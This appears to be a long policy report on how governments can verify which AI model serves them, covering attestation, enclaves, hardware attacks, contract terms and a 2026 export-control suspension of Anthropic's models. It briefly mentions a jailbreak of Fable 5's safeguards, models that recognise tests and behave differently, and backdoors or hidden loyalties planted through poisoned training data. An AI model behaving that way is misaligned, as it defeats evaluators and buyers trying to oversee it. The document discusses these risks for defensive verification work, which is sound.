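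Google's own code was the hardest part to handle. A program inside the enclave could copy the questions and send them out, so each side needs to check the other's code, but that code may contain trade secrets. The plan was to let each side black out parts of its code, as long as software confirmed that the hidden parts used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. Rewriting Gemini's software to fit this rule was too much work for the pilot, so some of the code went unchecked, which AVERI accepted. Google's services also signed and verified the statement of what the enclave was running. The prompts were therefore much better protected than in an ordinary API call, but AVERI still had to rely partly on Google to keep them secret from Google.

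Even a perfect enclave would not have prevented special treatment, because Google knew about the test and supplied the weights for it. A dishonest provider could load a better-behaved model into the enclave and serve a different one to its customers. To rule this out, the government would need proof that the two models were the same.

The pilot used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the method also has to work for larger models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting that May, notes that the most powerful models have several terabytes of weights and that current confidential computing is typically not practical for them. Two terabytes would fill at least 25 such chips, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

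In March 2026, CAISI agreed to do joint research with OpenMined on tests in which models, data or questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

When a model fails on secret questions, the government has to reveal something about the failure, because the provider can't easily fix a fault it knows nothing about. The government could describe the type of failure and write a few new examples, while keeping the original questions secret to check whether the fix works more generally.

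### What a test between rival states would need

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have studied a harder version of this problem, in which states check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) addresses how a model's owner can be sure that secret tests won't extract the model. One of its proposals is to limit how much information comes out. A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits, while one terabyte of weights contains eight trillion, so a tester would need eight billion such batches to extract that much data.

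This protection makes the tests less useful. A human auditor who sees only "pass" or "fail" can't follow up on a strange answer with a better question. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might one day do the follow-up inside the protected machine, and the operators would then wipe the agents' memory. Such limits seem unnecessary for a model already on sale, since the provider sells full answers to any customer, but they make more sense for tests that examine the weights.

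Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the protections in current AI chips, so they also propose "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that each side secures against the other. The tester supplies the chips, guards them and runs them. The model's owner controls the room around them, watches the operators, searches people as they leave and blocks every connection except the one that carries the agreed results. Neither side then has to trust a chip inside the other's data centre. Baker and colleagues say such clusters still need to be built.

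A buying government could ask a provider for an arrangement like this, but it has less leverage than a state in an arms control treaty. Treaty partners accept inspection because each wants to inspect the other. A provider that refuses a customer's request risks only the contract, and a small country's contract may not be worth the effort. Several governments could share one cluster and send their own tests to it. The provider might trust a neutral operator more than a foreign state. However, Baker and colleagues warn that a third party may take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence agencies that help major states detect cheating.

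## Can hardware prove which model is answering?

Google's trial with outside testers did not show that the Gemini model inside the enclave was the one Google's customers use. A ministry that tests a model in May and relies on it in June similarly needs proof that the weights used to answer its requests are the ones it tested. Protected hardware can in principle provide that proof without revealing the weights.

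### Hashes, signatures and protected memory

A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, called its hash. The common function SHA-256 gives 64 characters whether the file is a one-page letter or a terabyte of weights. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a set of weights without revealing them.

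A provider could publish the hash of one model and run another, so the ministry also needs a statement about what is running that the provider can't forge. A digital signature makes this possible, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Chip makers build secret keys into their chips and publish what outsiders need to check the signatures.

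The provider must also be unable to alter the software after the chip has signed a statement about it. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, prevents such changes by isolating a program and encrypting its memory with keys that the machine's operator does not have. On current servers, the protected area is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. Intel and AMD offer this protection on their main processors, and NVIDIA extends it to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large models.

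### From start-up to the signature check

Remote attestation combines these parts. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, began selling a service of this kind in September 2026, and Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes most of the steps. Adding a check of the weights, as some research designs do, gives this sequence:

1. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software that loads, including the firmware, the operating system and the program that runs the model. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
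2. The program loads the weights, which normally arrive as separate files, and hashes them. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, a design from 2026, the measured software already contains the expected hashes and won't load files that don't match.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys. The secret one never leaves the protected memory.
4. The customer's software sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
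5. The chip signs a report that covers the measurements, the hash of the weights, the public encryption key and the nonce.
6. The customer's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and the measurements against a list of approved versions. The nonce shows that the report is new.
7. If every check succeeds, the customer's software encrypts the request with the public key. Only the protected program can decrypt it.

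Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains that the customer's software repeats these checks for every session and refuses to connect if one fails. On AMD machines, the software checks the processor's evidence itself and relies on an NVIDIA service for the GPU. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token that expires within minutes.

The proof about the weights is indirect because the chip attests only to the program, which then reports the hash of the weights. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) therefore assumes that the program is open source, so that the customer can confirm it reports the hash of the model it runs. A secret program could report the hash of one model and run another. The chip's measurement of the program would not reveal this, because the customer would have nothing to compare it with.

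### A certificate that links a test to a service

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed a way to extend this proof from the test to everyday use. Suppose the ministry has 3,000 secret scenarios based on tender documents, and the provider has secret weights. The two sides first agree on an open-source program that will run the test and grade the answers. The program's hash is c05e (hashes in this example are shortened to four characters).

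The program starts in a protected machine, and both sides check the chip's report. The provider then encrypts its weights so that only this program can read them, and the ministry does the same with its scenarios. The program hashes both files, getting 9f3a for the weights and 41c7 for the scenarios, and runs the test. The chip signs a certificate stating that program c05e ran tests 41c7 on weights 9f3a and found 12 serious errors in 3,000. The certificate goes into a public log that nobody can edit without being noticed.

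In June, an official wants to send a real tender document to the model. The provider's serving program, which is also open source and has the measurement d8b2, has loaded a set of weights and hashed them. The ministry's software asks for a signed report with a new nonce. It finds d8b2 and 9f3a in the report, looks up 9f3a in the log and finds the ministry's own test result. It sends the document only after these checks succeed. The answer comes back with another signed statement, which links the weights, request, answer and test result.

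| What a dishonest provider might try | Why the ministry would notice |
|---|---|
| Load a cheaper model | The serving program reports a hash other than 9f3a |
| Alter the serving program so that it always reports 9f3a | The program's own measurement is no longer d8b2 |
| Send a report recorded last month | The report lacks the new nonce |
| Pass the request to an unprotected server | That server can't decrypt it |
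| Improve the test result in the certificate | The chip's signature no longer matches |

The ministry knows how these weights performed on its own scenarios and that the same weights are producing the current answers, so it doesn't need to know what the provider calls them. If the provider switched to a new version, the check would fail at the next session, whereas the statistical comparisons described earlier need many requests and can miss small changes. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the check would also catch an honest mistake, such as deploying the wrong version.

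### What prototypes have shown about cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights. The protected machines had no GPU, so the researchers compressed the model to four bits per weight and ran it on ordinary processors. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks.

The prototype worked but produced only 1.84 tokens a second, so 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours, compared with about eight minutes on an unprotected GPU. The protected processor cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for an unprotected processor.

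Compression also affected accuracy. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly in the protected machine, while the uncompressed model answered 58.9% correctly on the GPU. Part of the gap arose because the uncompressed model could take in longer texts. The design includes a certificate that one file is a compressed version of another, but this doesn't show that the two versions behave alike. A ministry should insist on testing the version the provider will serve.

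Measurements on GPUs with built-in protection suggest that speed is not a serious obstacle for models of moderate size.

| Measurement | Model and hardware | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed, on ordinary processors | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, up from $2.61 without protection |
| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100 | Output 3% slower with 64 requests at once, 15% slower with one |
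| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters, on four or eight NVIDIA B200s | Output about 1.5% slower on four chips, 3% on eight |

The figures in the second row come from Cai and colleagues, who also studied software tests for substituted models. Those in the last row come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for the company Confidential.ai, and they assumed the security worked and measured only speed. They found speed losses of 30% to 40% in some set-ups, which they attribute mainly to software that nobody had adapted to the protected mode.

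A machine with eight B200 chips has about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, so a model with several terabytes of weights would need more than one machine. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that arrangement, but they expect protection to be harder to provide when data has to travel between machines.

Imamura has proposed a successor that would also cover secret software. One protected machine would build the program from its source code, and another would audit the same code. Their certificates would link the running program to the audit result without revealing the code. So far, the prototype only issues certificates for Python scripts it has checked with a security scanner. Applying the method to a language model's weights is still a proposal.

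### What a matching hash leaves open

If the hardware is sound, the chain proves that a particular set of weights got a particular result on a particular test, and that measured software is now using the same weights. This would stop a provider from giving the examiner one model and customers another. A model could still recognise the test and behave differently in use, because its hash would be the same in both cases.

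A hash also does not reveal whether the weights contain a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne note that poisoned training examples can bias a model without leaving an obvious trace in the finished system. The ministry's certificate would show 12 errors in 3,000 scenarios whether or not some untested phrase made the model favour one bidder. If the weights did contain such a backdoor, attestation would only prove that every copy of the model had the same weights, including the backdoor.

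The certificate's value also depends on who chose the test. Imamura warns that a developer could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones. If a mediocre model has a 10% chance of doing well on any one test suite, it has about an 88% chance of doing well on at least one of 20 unrelated suites. A ministry can avoid this by supplying the scenarios itself, or at least by naming the test before the provider runs it.

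The proof covers only the parts of the serving stack that someone has measured. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and different safeguards, so a hash of the weights would be the same for both. Some methods Anthropic named for its covert safeguard on Fable 5, such as changing the request, could also leave the weight files untouched. A customer could detect these methods only by measuring and inspecting the program that handles requests. Retraining could put its changes in a small separate file, which would need its own hash.

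*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) covers more of the stack. Its method hashes the base weights together with such an extra file, then ties each output to the model, the input and the standing instructions. A ministry would also want the measured settings to include the filters, the reasoning effort and the randomness of the answers. Encryption helps with filters outside the protected machine, because they would receive only scrambled text and could not react to its content. But if the model searches the web or calls another service, the certificate doesn't cover the systems that supply those results. Imamura adds that a shared software library on the server can change without altering the measured application, so the platform has to measure the library separately.

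Measuring more of the stack also produces more mismatches. A security update to the operating system changes a measurement even if the model's answers stay the same. Cohere handles this by publishing signed lists of approved versions, which the customer's software downloads. This keeps the service running, but Cohere decides which changes pass. The attestation result includes the list's version and hash, so a ministry could compare these with the ones in force during its tests and repeat some tests after a change.

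### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that undermines the protection on current Intel and AMD servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that the attack requires less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment and is within a hobbyist's abilities. An earlier study had put the cost of such an attack at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of its operating system.

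The attack threatens attestation as well as secrecy. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports on any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the work with no protection. Someone with such a key could serve any model and report the hash 9f3a, and the ministry's software would accept the report.

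SecurityWeek explains that two other physical attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the newer machines that current confidential services depend on. Intel has indicated that a software update cannot fix the underlying weakness in its current processors. Neither Intel nor AMD promises that its products will prevent physical attacks.

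This position is reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a cloud company and worries about remote hackers. It is much less reassuring for a government checking a provider that runs its own data centres, because that provider has physical access to the machines and controls their operating systems. Attestation remains useful against mistakes, cut corners and most dishonest employees, but a cost of $1,000 would not deter a company that has decided to deceive a government.

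Imamura recommends that a party with no reason to cheat, such as a large cloud company, host the machines that issue certificates. The same reasoning applies to the machines that serve the model. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a machine is in a known secure location, or accept only listed processors. With such checks, a provider that rented its machines would need the cloud company's help to forge a report. This safeguard is weaker if the cloud company has invested in the provider or sells the model itself.

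### Who holds the signing keys

Even without a physical attack, the customer has to trust the company that issues the keys. Cai and colleagues describe protected hardware as moving trust from the provider to the chip maker. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American, and so is Amazon, whose hardware signed the reports in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues. A European ministry using an American model would therefore rely on a second company under the same government. InfoQ (2025) relays an online commenter's point that a manufacturer holding the keys could share access, willingly or under compulsion.

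A second company still makes deception harder, because more people would have to take part and keep quiet. The benefit is greater if the provider and the chip maker answer to different governments, as Cohere and NVIDIA do. A customer would get less assurance from Google when it uses its own chips, because Google would develop the model, operate the machine and sign the report.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each customer can choose which signature to trust. A ministry could go further and require matching certificates from all of them, so that a forger would need every maker's key. But this would put both sides' secrets on every type of machine, and breaking any one type could leak them. Using several American makers would also give little protection against an order from the American government.

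States that distrust each other's chip makers face the same problem in arms control. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into AI chips, and warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governments should rely on safeguards that would probably reveal tampering, as in international nuclear inspections, rather than wait for hardware that nobody can break. A ministry could use sealed machines and unannounced visits, but would need the provider's consent.

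### Proof by mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip or its maker. The provider first commits to its weights by publishing a value that works like a hash. After each answer, it computes a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from that request. The customer can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. Physical access to the server does not help anyone cheat.

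Zero-knowledge proofs are difficult to use because they require so much computation. Protected hardware runs nearly the same program and adds modest overhead. A zero-knowledge system has to express every step of the model's work as equations, and the computation needed for the proof grows with the number of steps. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than ordinary use of a model. Imamura notes that some efficient systems also need several parties to carry out a trusted set-up first.

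In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems may be faster, but frontier models are far larger. Proving every answer from such a model does not look practical for everyday government work.

Spot checks would require fewer proofs. The provider could commit to all its answers for a day, and the ministry could choose 50 at random and demand a proof for each. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 10% of the answers, the chance that all 50 checks missed it would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take about 12.5 hours. The provider would have to store enough information to repeat each run exactly, including its random choices. The ministry would learn of a substitution only after using the answers.

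A zero-knowledge proof has the same limits as attestation for assessing behaviour. It shows which weights produced an answer, but those weights can still contain a hidden objective.

### What providers offer in 2026

Technology companies have mostly built confidential computing to protect customers' data, and proof of the model's identity is at best a by-product.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute protects Apple users' personal data when a request is too demanding for their device. Apple publishes the server software so that outsiders can inspect it. Google's *Private AI Compute* is similarly meant to let AI features on users' devices use Gemini models in the cloud while keeping personal data out of Google's reach. Google says that only attested programs run on the trusted machines and that administrators can't get into them. An outside security firm, NCC Group (2025), spent 100 person-days reviewing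 Google's system, but the review did not cover the AMD-based part of the platform. A ministry that buys Gemini through the ordinary API does not get these protections.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design that would protect both the company's model weights and its customers' data. A small trusted program decrypts the data, passes it to the chips that run the model and encrypts the results. Most of the other software stays outside the trusted part, where Anthropic can change it often without putting the secrets at risk. But the design would give a ministry little assurance about stability, because changes to the untrusted software might still affect the answers. Anthropic calls the work early research and does not promise a product. Anthropic would also rely on its cloud suppliers for physical security, at least at first.

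In Anthropic's design, a key server releases decryption keys only to machines that have proved what they are running. Anthropic is exploring whether outside parties could run such servers. An auditor running one could withhold the keys to a ministry's data from any machine not running the approved software. If that software checked the hash of the model's weights, the data would never reach a substituted model.

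Microsoft's Azure cloud appears to come closer to what a ministry needs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Azure's confidential service has a publicly verifiable policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the standing instructions. A customer could use this policy to see when an approved version changes. To connect its own tests to the service, a ministry would also need a certificate for the same version.

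Cohere's encrypted service attaches an attestation certificate to every answer. At launch, the company planned to publish the full serving stack (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The documentation now describes the code as open source and says that outsiders can rebuild it and compare the measurements. It lists the firmware, operating system, serving program and rules on permitted software among the measured items, but it does not mention the model's weights, so a customer would have to ask whether the measured software checks them.

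The service also runs only models that fit on one H100 chip. Cohere's *Supported Models* lists a small Cohere coding model and several families of open models, such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, but not Cohere's main Command models. For an open model, a ministry can compute the correct hash from the published weights, so it need not rely on the provider for it. Cohere's *Security Model* says that some firmware from chip makers and cloud companies is closed, and that whoever operates the machines can still switch the service off.

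| Design | Whose secrets it protects | What a customer can check about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Users of Apple devices | The server software, which Apple publishes |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Users of Google's AI features | That the device is connected to an attested system |
| Anthropic's research design | Anthropic and its customers | Nothing yet, because it is not a product |
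| Azure's confidential service | Customers | Approved versions of the model and its instructions |
| Cohere's encrypted service | Customers | The serving software; the documentation does not mention the weights |

The model could instead run on the customer's premises. In a reference design from NVIDIA, the provider sends encrypted weights to a machine there, and both sides can check the protected environment before the model runs. The government would then control physical access, so the provider could no longer tamper with the machine. But the government could use an attack like TEE.fail to steal the weights, which gives the provider a reason to refuse. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, has proposed an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware. The standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, according to *A new open standard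 locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

As of December 2026, no frontier provider appears to let API customers verify the weights of its strongest models. To offer this, a provider would have to run these models on protected machines, open its serving software to inspection and tell customers about each change. A much smaller step, which would take almost no effort, would be to publish the hash of every model version it releases. This would commit the provider to a particular file for each version, and an auditor with access to its servers could check whether they were running that file. The hash alone would not prove which weights answered a request.

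## What can a contract promise, and what can the provider's own government override?

If tests, audits and hardware leave a question open, a ministry can ask the provider to answer it in writing. A signed answer is weak assurance because it rests on the provider's word. But having to sign gives the provider a reason to check the answer first, and the ministry has a remedy if the answer is false. Some contract terms, such as a right to run tests or see logs, also produce evidence.

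### Who would notice a broken promise?

| Promise | Who could detect a breach | What the contract could provide |
|---|---|---|
| A dated version of the model will stay the same | The ministry, roughly, by comparing answers; an auditor with access to the servers | A refund, a return to the old version, a right to leave |
| The provider will give notice before it changes or retires a model | The ministry, if the change is large enough to see | A period with both versions available, a right to leave |
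| The provider will report incidents | Mostly the provider's own staff; sometimes a victim or a journalist | Damages, suspension of use |
| The serving stack contains no undisclosed instructions | The provider's staff; an auditor who can read the live configuration | Disclosure, correction, a right to leave |
| The model has no hidden loyalty | Possibly nobody; a whistleblower or an auditor with training records has the best chance | A right to leave, and damages if the ministry can prove the breach |
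| The ministry's auditor may inspect | The ministry, if the provider refuses; perhaps nobody, if the provider leaves records out | Withheld payment, suspension of use |
| The provider will keep its security and management certificates | The body that issues them | A right to leave |

Damages are often worth less than they seem. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limited liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. A ministry that paid €1 million a year could recover only about that much, even if a slanted summary from the model had led it to award a €200 million contract to the wrong bidder. A right to leave quickly, with the provider's help in switching to another service, may be worth more.

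A provider knows which instructions it adds to requests, so it can say without qualification that it has disclosed them all. But it may not know whether its model has a hidden loyalty, so it can't honestly guarantee that there is none. A ministry could instead ask the provider to sign three statements: that it has not planted a loyalty, that it knows of none, and that it took certain listed steps to look for one. An auditor can check the last statement against the provider's records.

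A home government might forbid the provider to reveal an order. Some internet companies have tried to get round such bans with a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret order. If the statement stops appearing, customers can infer that the company may have received one. The method is legally uncertain, since a government might order the company to keep publishing the statement.

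Certificates cover less than ministries may assume. SOC 2 is an independent accounting firm's report on a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls for matters such as availability and confidentiality. In the stronger version, Type 2, the firm tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and division of responsibility. Both can provide evidence that a company controls who may change a model, but neither requires anyone to search the model for hidden objectives. A company could also keep both certificates while updating its model every week.

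### What real contract texts contain

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has drafted some of the most detailed public terms. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and would have required contractors to make a reasonable effort to offer a new model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major version change and 15 days before a minor one. Fifteen days is enough for serious testing, since even at 150 questions every three hours, a ministry could run 3,000 scenarios in two and a half days.

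The draft would also have let the government test the live system at any time with its own automated benchmarks. The benchmarks would have counted as government data, which the contractor could not use for training. The system would have had to record which model handled a request and why. If a change made answers materially more biased or less truthful, the contractor would have had to report it within seven days of identifying the problem, so a contractor that didn't look for such problems would not have had to report them.

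The draft would have given contractors 72 hours to report a security incident. It took its definition of "incident" from a federal law that mainly covers interference "without lawful authority". A foreign ministry that copied this definition might be told if a criminal tampered with the model, but not if the provider's own government lawfully ordered a change.

GSA published a narrower version of its proposed AI contract clause in June, after industry objected. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), contractors would not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. If the American government does not demand the weights when it buys a model, a foreign ministry with a much smaller budget is unlikely to get them through a contract.

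The March version would have banned foreign AI from these contracts. The June version tells contractors to maximise their use of models that American companies develop and run free of foreign control. GSA also asked for comments on whether the clause dealt with the risk that a model under foreign control could change covertly "without changing the contracting entity". Governments outside the US face the same risk when they buy an American model.

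One especially useful provision of the March draft would have required contractors to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. An Estonian ministry could adapt it and ask the provider to disclose every change it makes at the request of another government, including the provider's own.

Promises become weaker when a ministry buys through an intermediary. Baker Botts, a law firm, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to an American agency. Under the March draft, the company would have had to vouch for an AI provider whose API terms it had accepted with a click and could not negotiate. The June version divides the duties among the companies that develop the model, host it, adapt it and deliver the finished service. A ministry could use the same division to find out who can keep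 each promise.

The EU's model clauses for buying AI, which public buyers updated in March 2025, come in a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others. The full version follows the AI Act closely and covers risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and audits. The clauses leave liability and the choice of law to the main contract, so a ministry that adds them to a provider's standard terms may have poor remedies if the provider breaches its otherwise good duties. They are also better suited to a system built or adapted for a public body than to a general API sold to everyone.

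| Text | What it offers a buyer | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US budget office memorandum M-25-22, April 2025 | Subjects that federal AI contracts must cover | On American agencies; it reaches providers only through contracts |
| GSA's draft of March 2026 | Overlap between versions, notice of harmful changes, testing rights | No |
| GSA's draft of June 2026 | Duties for each company in the supply chain, notice before termination | No, it is a proposal |
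| EU model clauses, March 2025 | Documentation, logs, oversight, audits | Only if both sides put them in a contract |
| Providers' standard terms | Access to the service, rules on data, some notice of retirement | Yes, but the provider writes them and limits its liability |
| UK memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Cooperation on research, security and public services | No |

GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the official notice of the June draft, describes the draft as a way to gather comments before the agency decides what to do next. Providers' own notice periods tend to cover the retirement of models. In 2025, for example, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That promise did not cover changes to filters, and it did not help when the American government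 intervened in June 2026.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the US government.

Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, the letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

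Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it would obey the directive but called it disproportionate. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

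The government had some grounds for concern, because Fable has the same weights as Mythos 5 and a broader jailbreak could expose much greater hacking abilities. But it did not publish its reasoning. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control agency, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated access through an API as a controlled export. The export control agency had said in official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the agency power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that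 power. A ministry's lawyers reading the rules in May could therefore reasonably have concluded that export controls did not apply to its API account. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

On 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day.

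### What Anthropic undertook in return

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The letter also reserves the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for restoring them and gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

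Anthropic said it would give American officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on attackers before publishing them. It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard.

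These undertakings affect foreign customers, who had no part in the negotiations. A ministry that tested Fable's filters aggressively might be reported to American officials for suspected misuse. The new filter that Anthropic trained during the talks also blocked more harmless coding requests for users everywhere. This is a documented case of a home government's pressure changing how a model behaves for foreign customers, though the change was public and meant to improve security.

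Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5 "to ensure alignment across the US Government", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. This most naturally means agreement among government agencies, which would make sense after a decision made without joint review. Bove's article paraphrased it as "alignment" with US interests, which could suggest that officials had adjusted the model's goals, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic changed them. A foreign ministry still has reason to note that the provider's home government approved the model before foreigners regained access.

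### What the contracts did for foreign customers

Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access with no warning and no contractual remedy. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the directive also blocked the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered the European Union days earlier.

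Most contracts were not written for an interruption like this. Spencer Fane observes that the 18 days were longer than the faults for which providers usually give credits, but shorter than the failures that let a customer end the contract. A common promise of 99.9% availability allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, but such promises often exclude interruptions that a government causes. Even a full refund for the 18 days would have been about €49,000 on a contract worth €1 million a year.

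A provider can't promise to disobey its own government, but its contract can set out what happens if it has to obey. The law firm Spencer Fane recommends terms that set how quickly the provider must offer another model, when fees stop and when the customer may leave. It also suggests that providers disclose any pending or threatened export order and tell customers promptly if one arrives. Another term could treat a filter demanded by a government as a material change to the service, which would let the ministry repeat its tests and leave without a penalty if the results were worse.

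These terms work only if the provider is free to disclose government orders. Anthropic announced the June directive within hours, although the government had sent it privately. Just Security explains that Commerce often uses such private letters, mostly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. A customer can't assume that the next order will become public as quickly.

### Other powers of a home government

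A provider's home government can also demand information, as the United States can under the CLOUD Act. Anthropic decided to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. This helps protect the model, but it also means Anthropic may hold a month of a ministry's requests that the US government could demand.

The provider's government might also try to change the terms on which a company supplies its model. In February 2026, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without its usual restrictions. He did not carry out the threat. An order to slant the answers that foreigners receive would be much more extreme, and there is no public evidence that the American government has given one.

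Chinese law raises similar questions. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep secret what they know about it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The rules do not apply to services offered only abroad, but if a company trains one model for both markets, the exported version may still reflect them. This could help explain why American testers found Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers.

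American companies can resist their government in public much more easily than Chinese ones can. Anthropic criticised the June directive on the day it arrived and has sued the US government over another matter. Outsiders would be less likely to learn of an order to a Chinese provider. But many of the best Chinese models have downloadable weights, and later orders to the provider would not affect a government that runs its own copy.

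### The Pentagon's case against a provider

In 2026, the US Department of War argued that Anthropic's influence over its own model was a security risk. Anthropic is an American company, but the argument would also apply to a government that buys from abroad.

The dispute began over two restrictions in Anthropic's contracts, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. In early March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, excluding it from parts of the department's work. Two courts reached opposite results.

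| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A provision on defence procurement, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Was Anthropic such a risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
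| Was the measure punishment for Anthropic's views? | Yes, and therefore unlawful | No, it followed from refusing a contract term |

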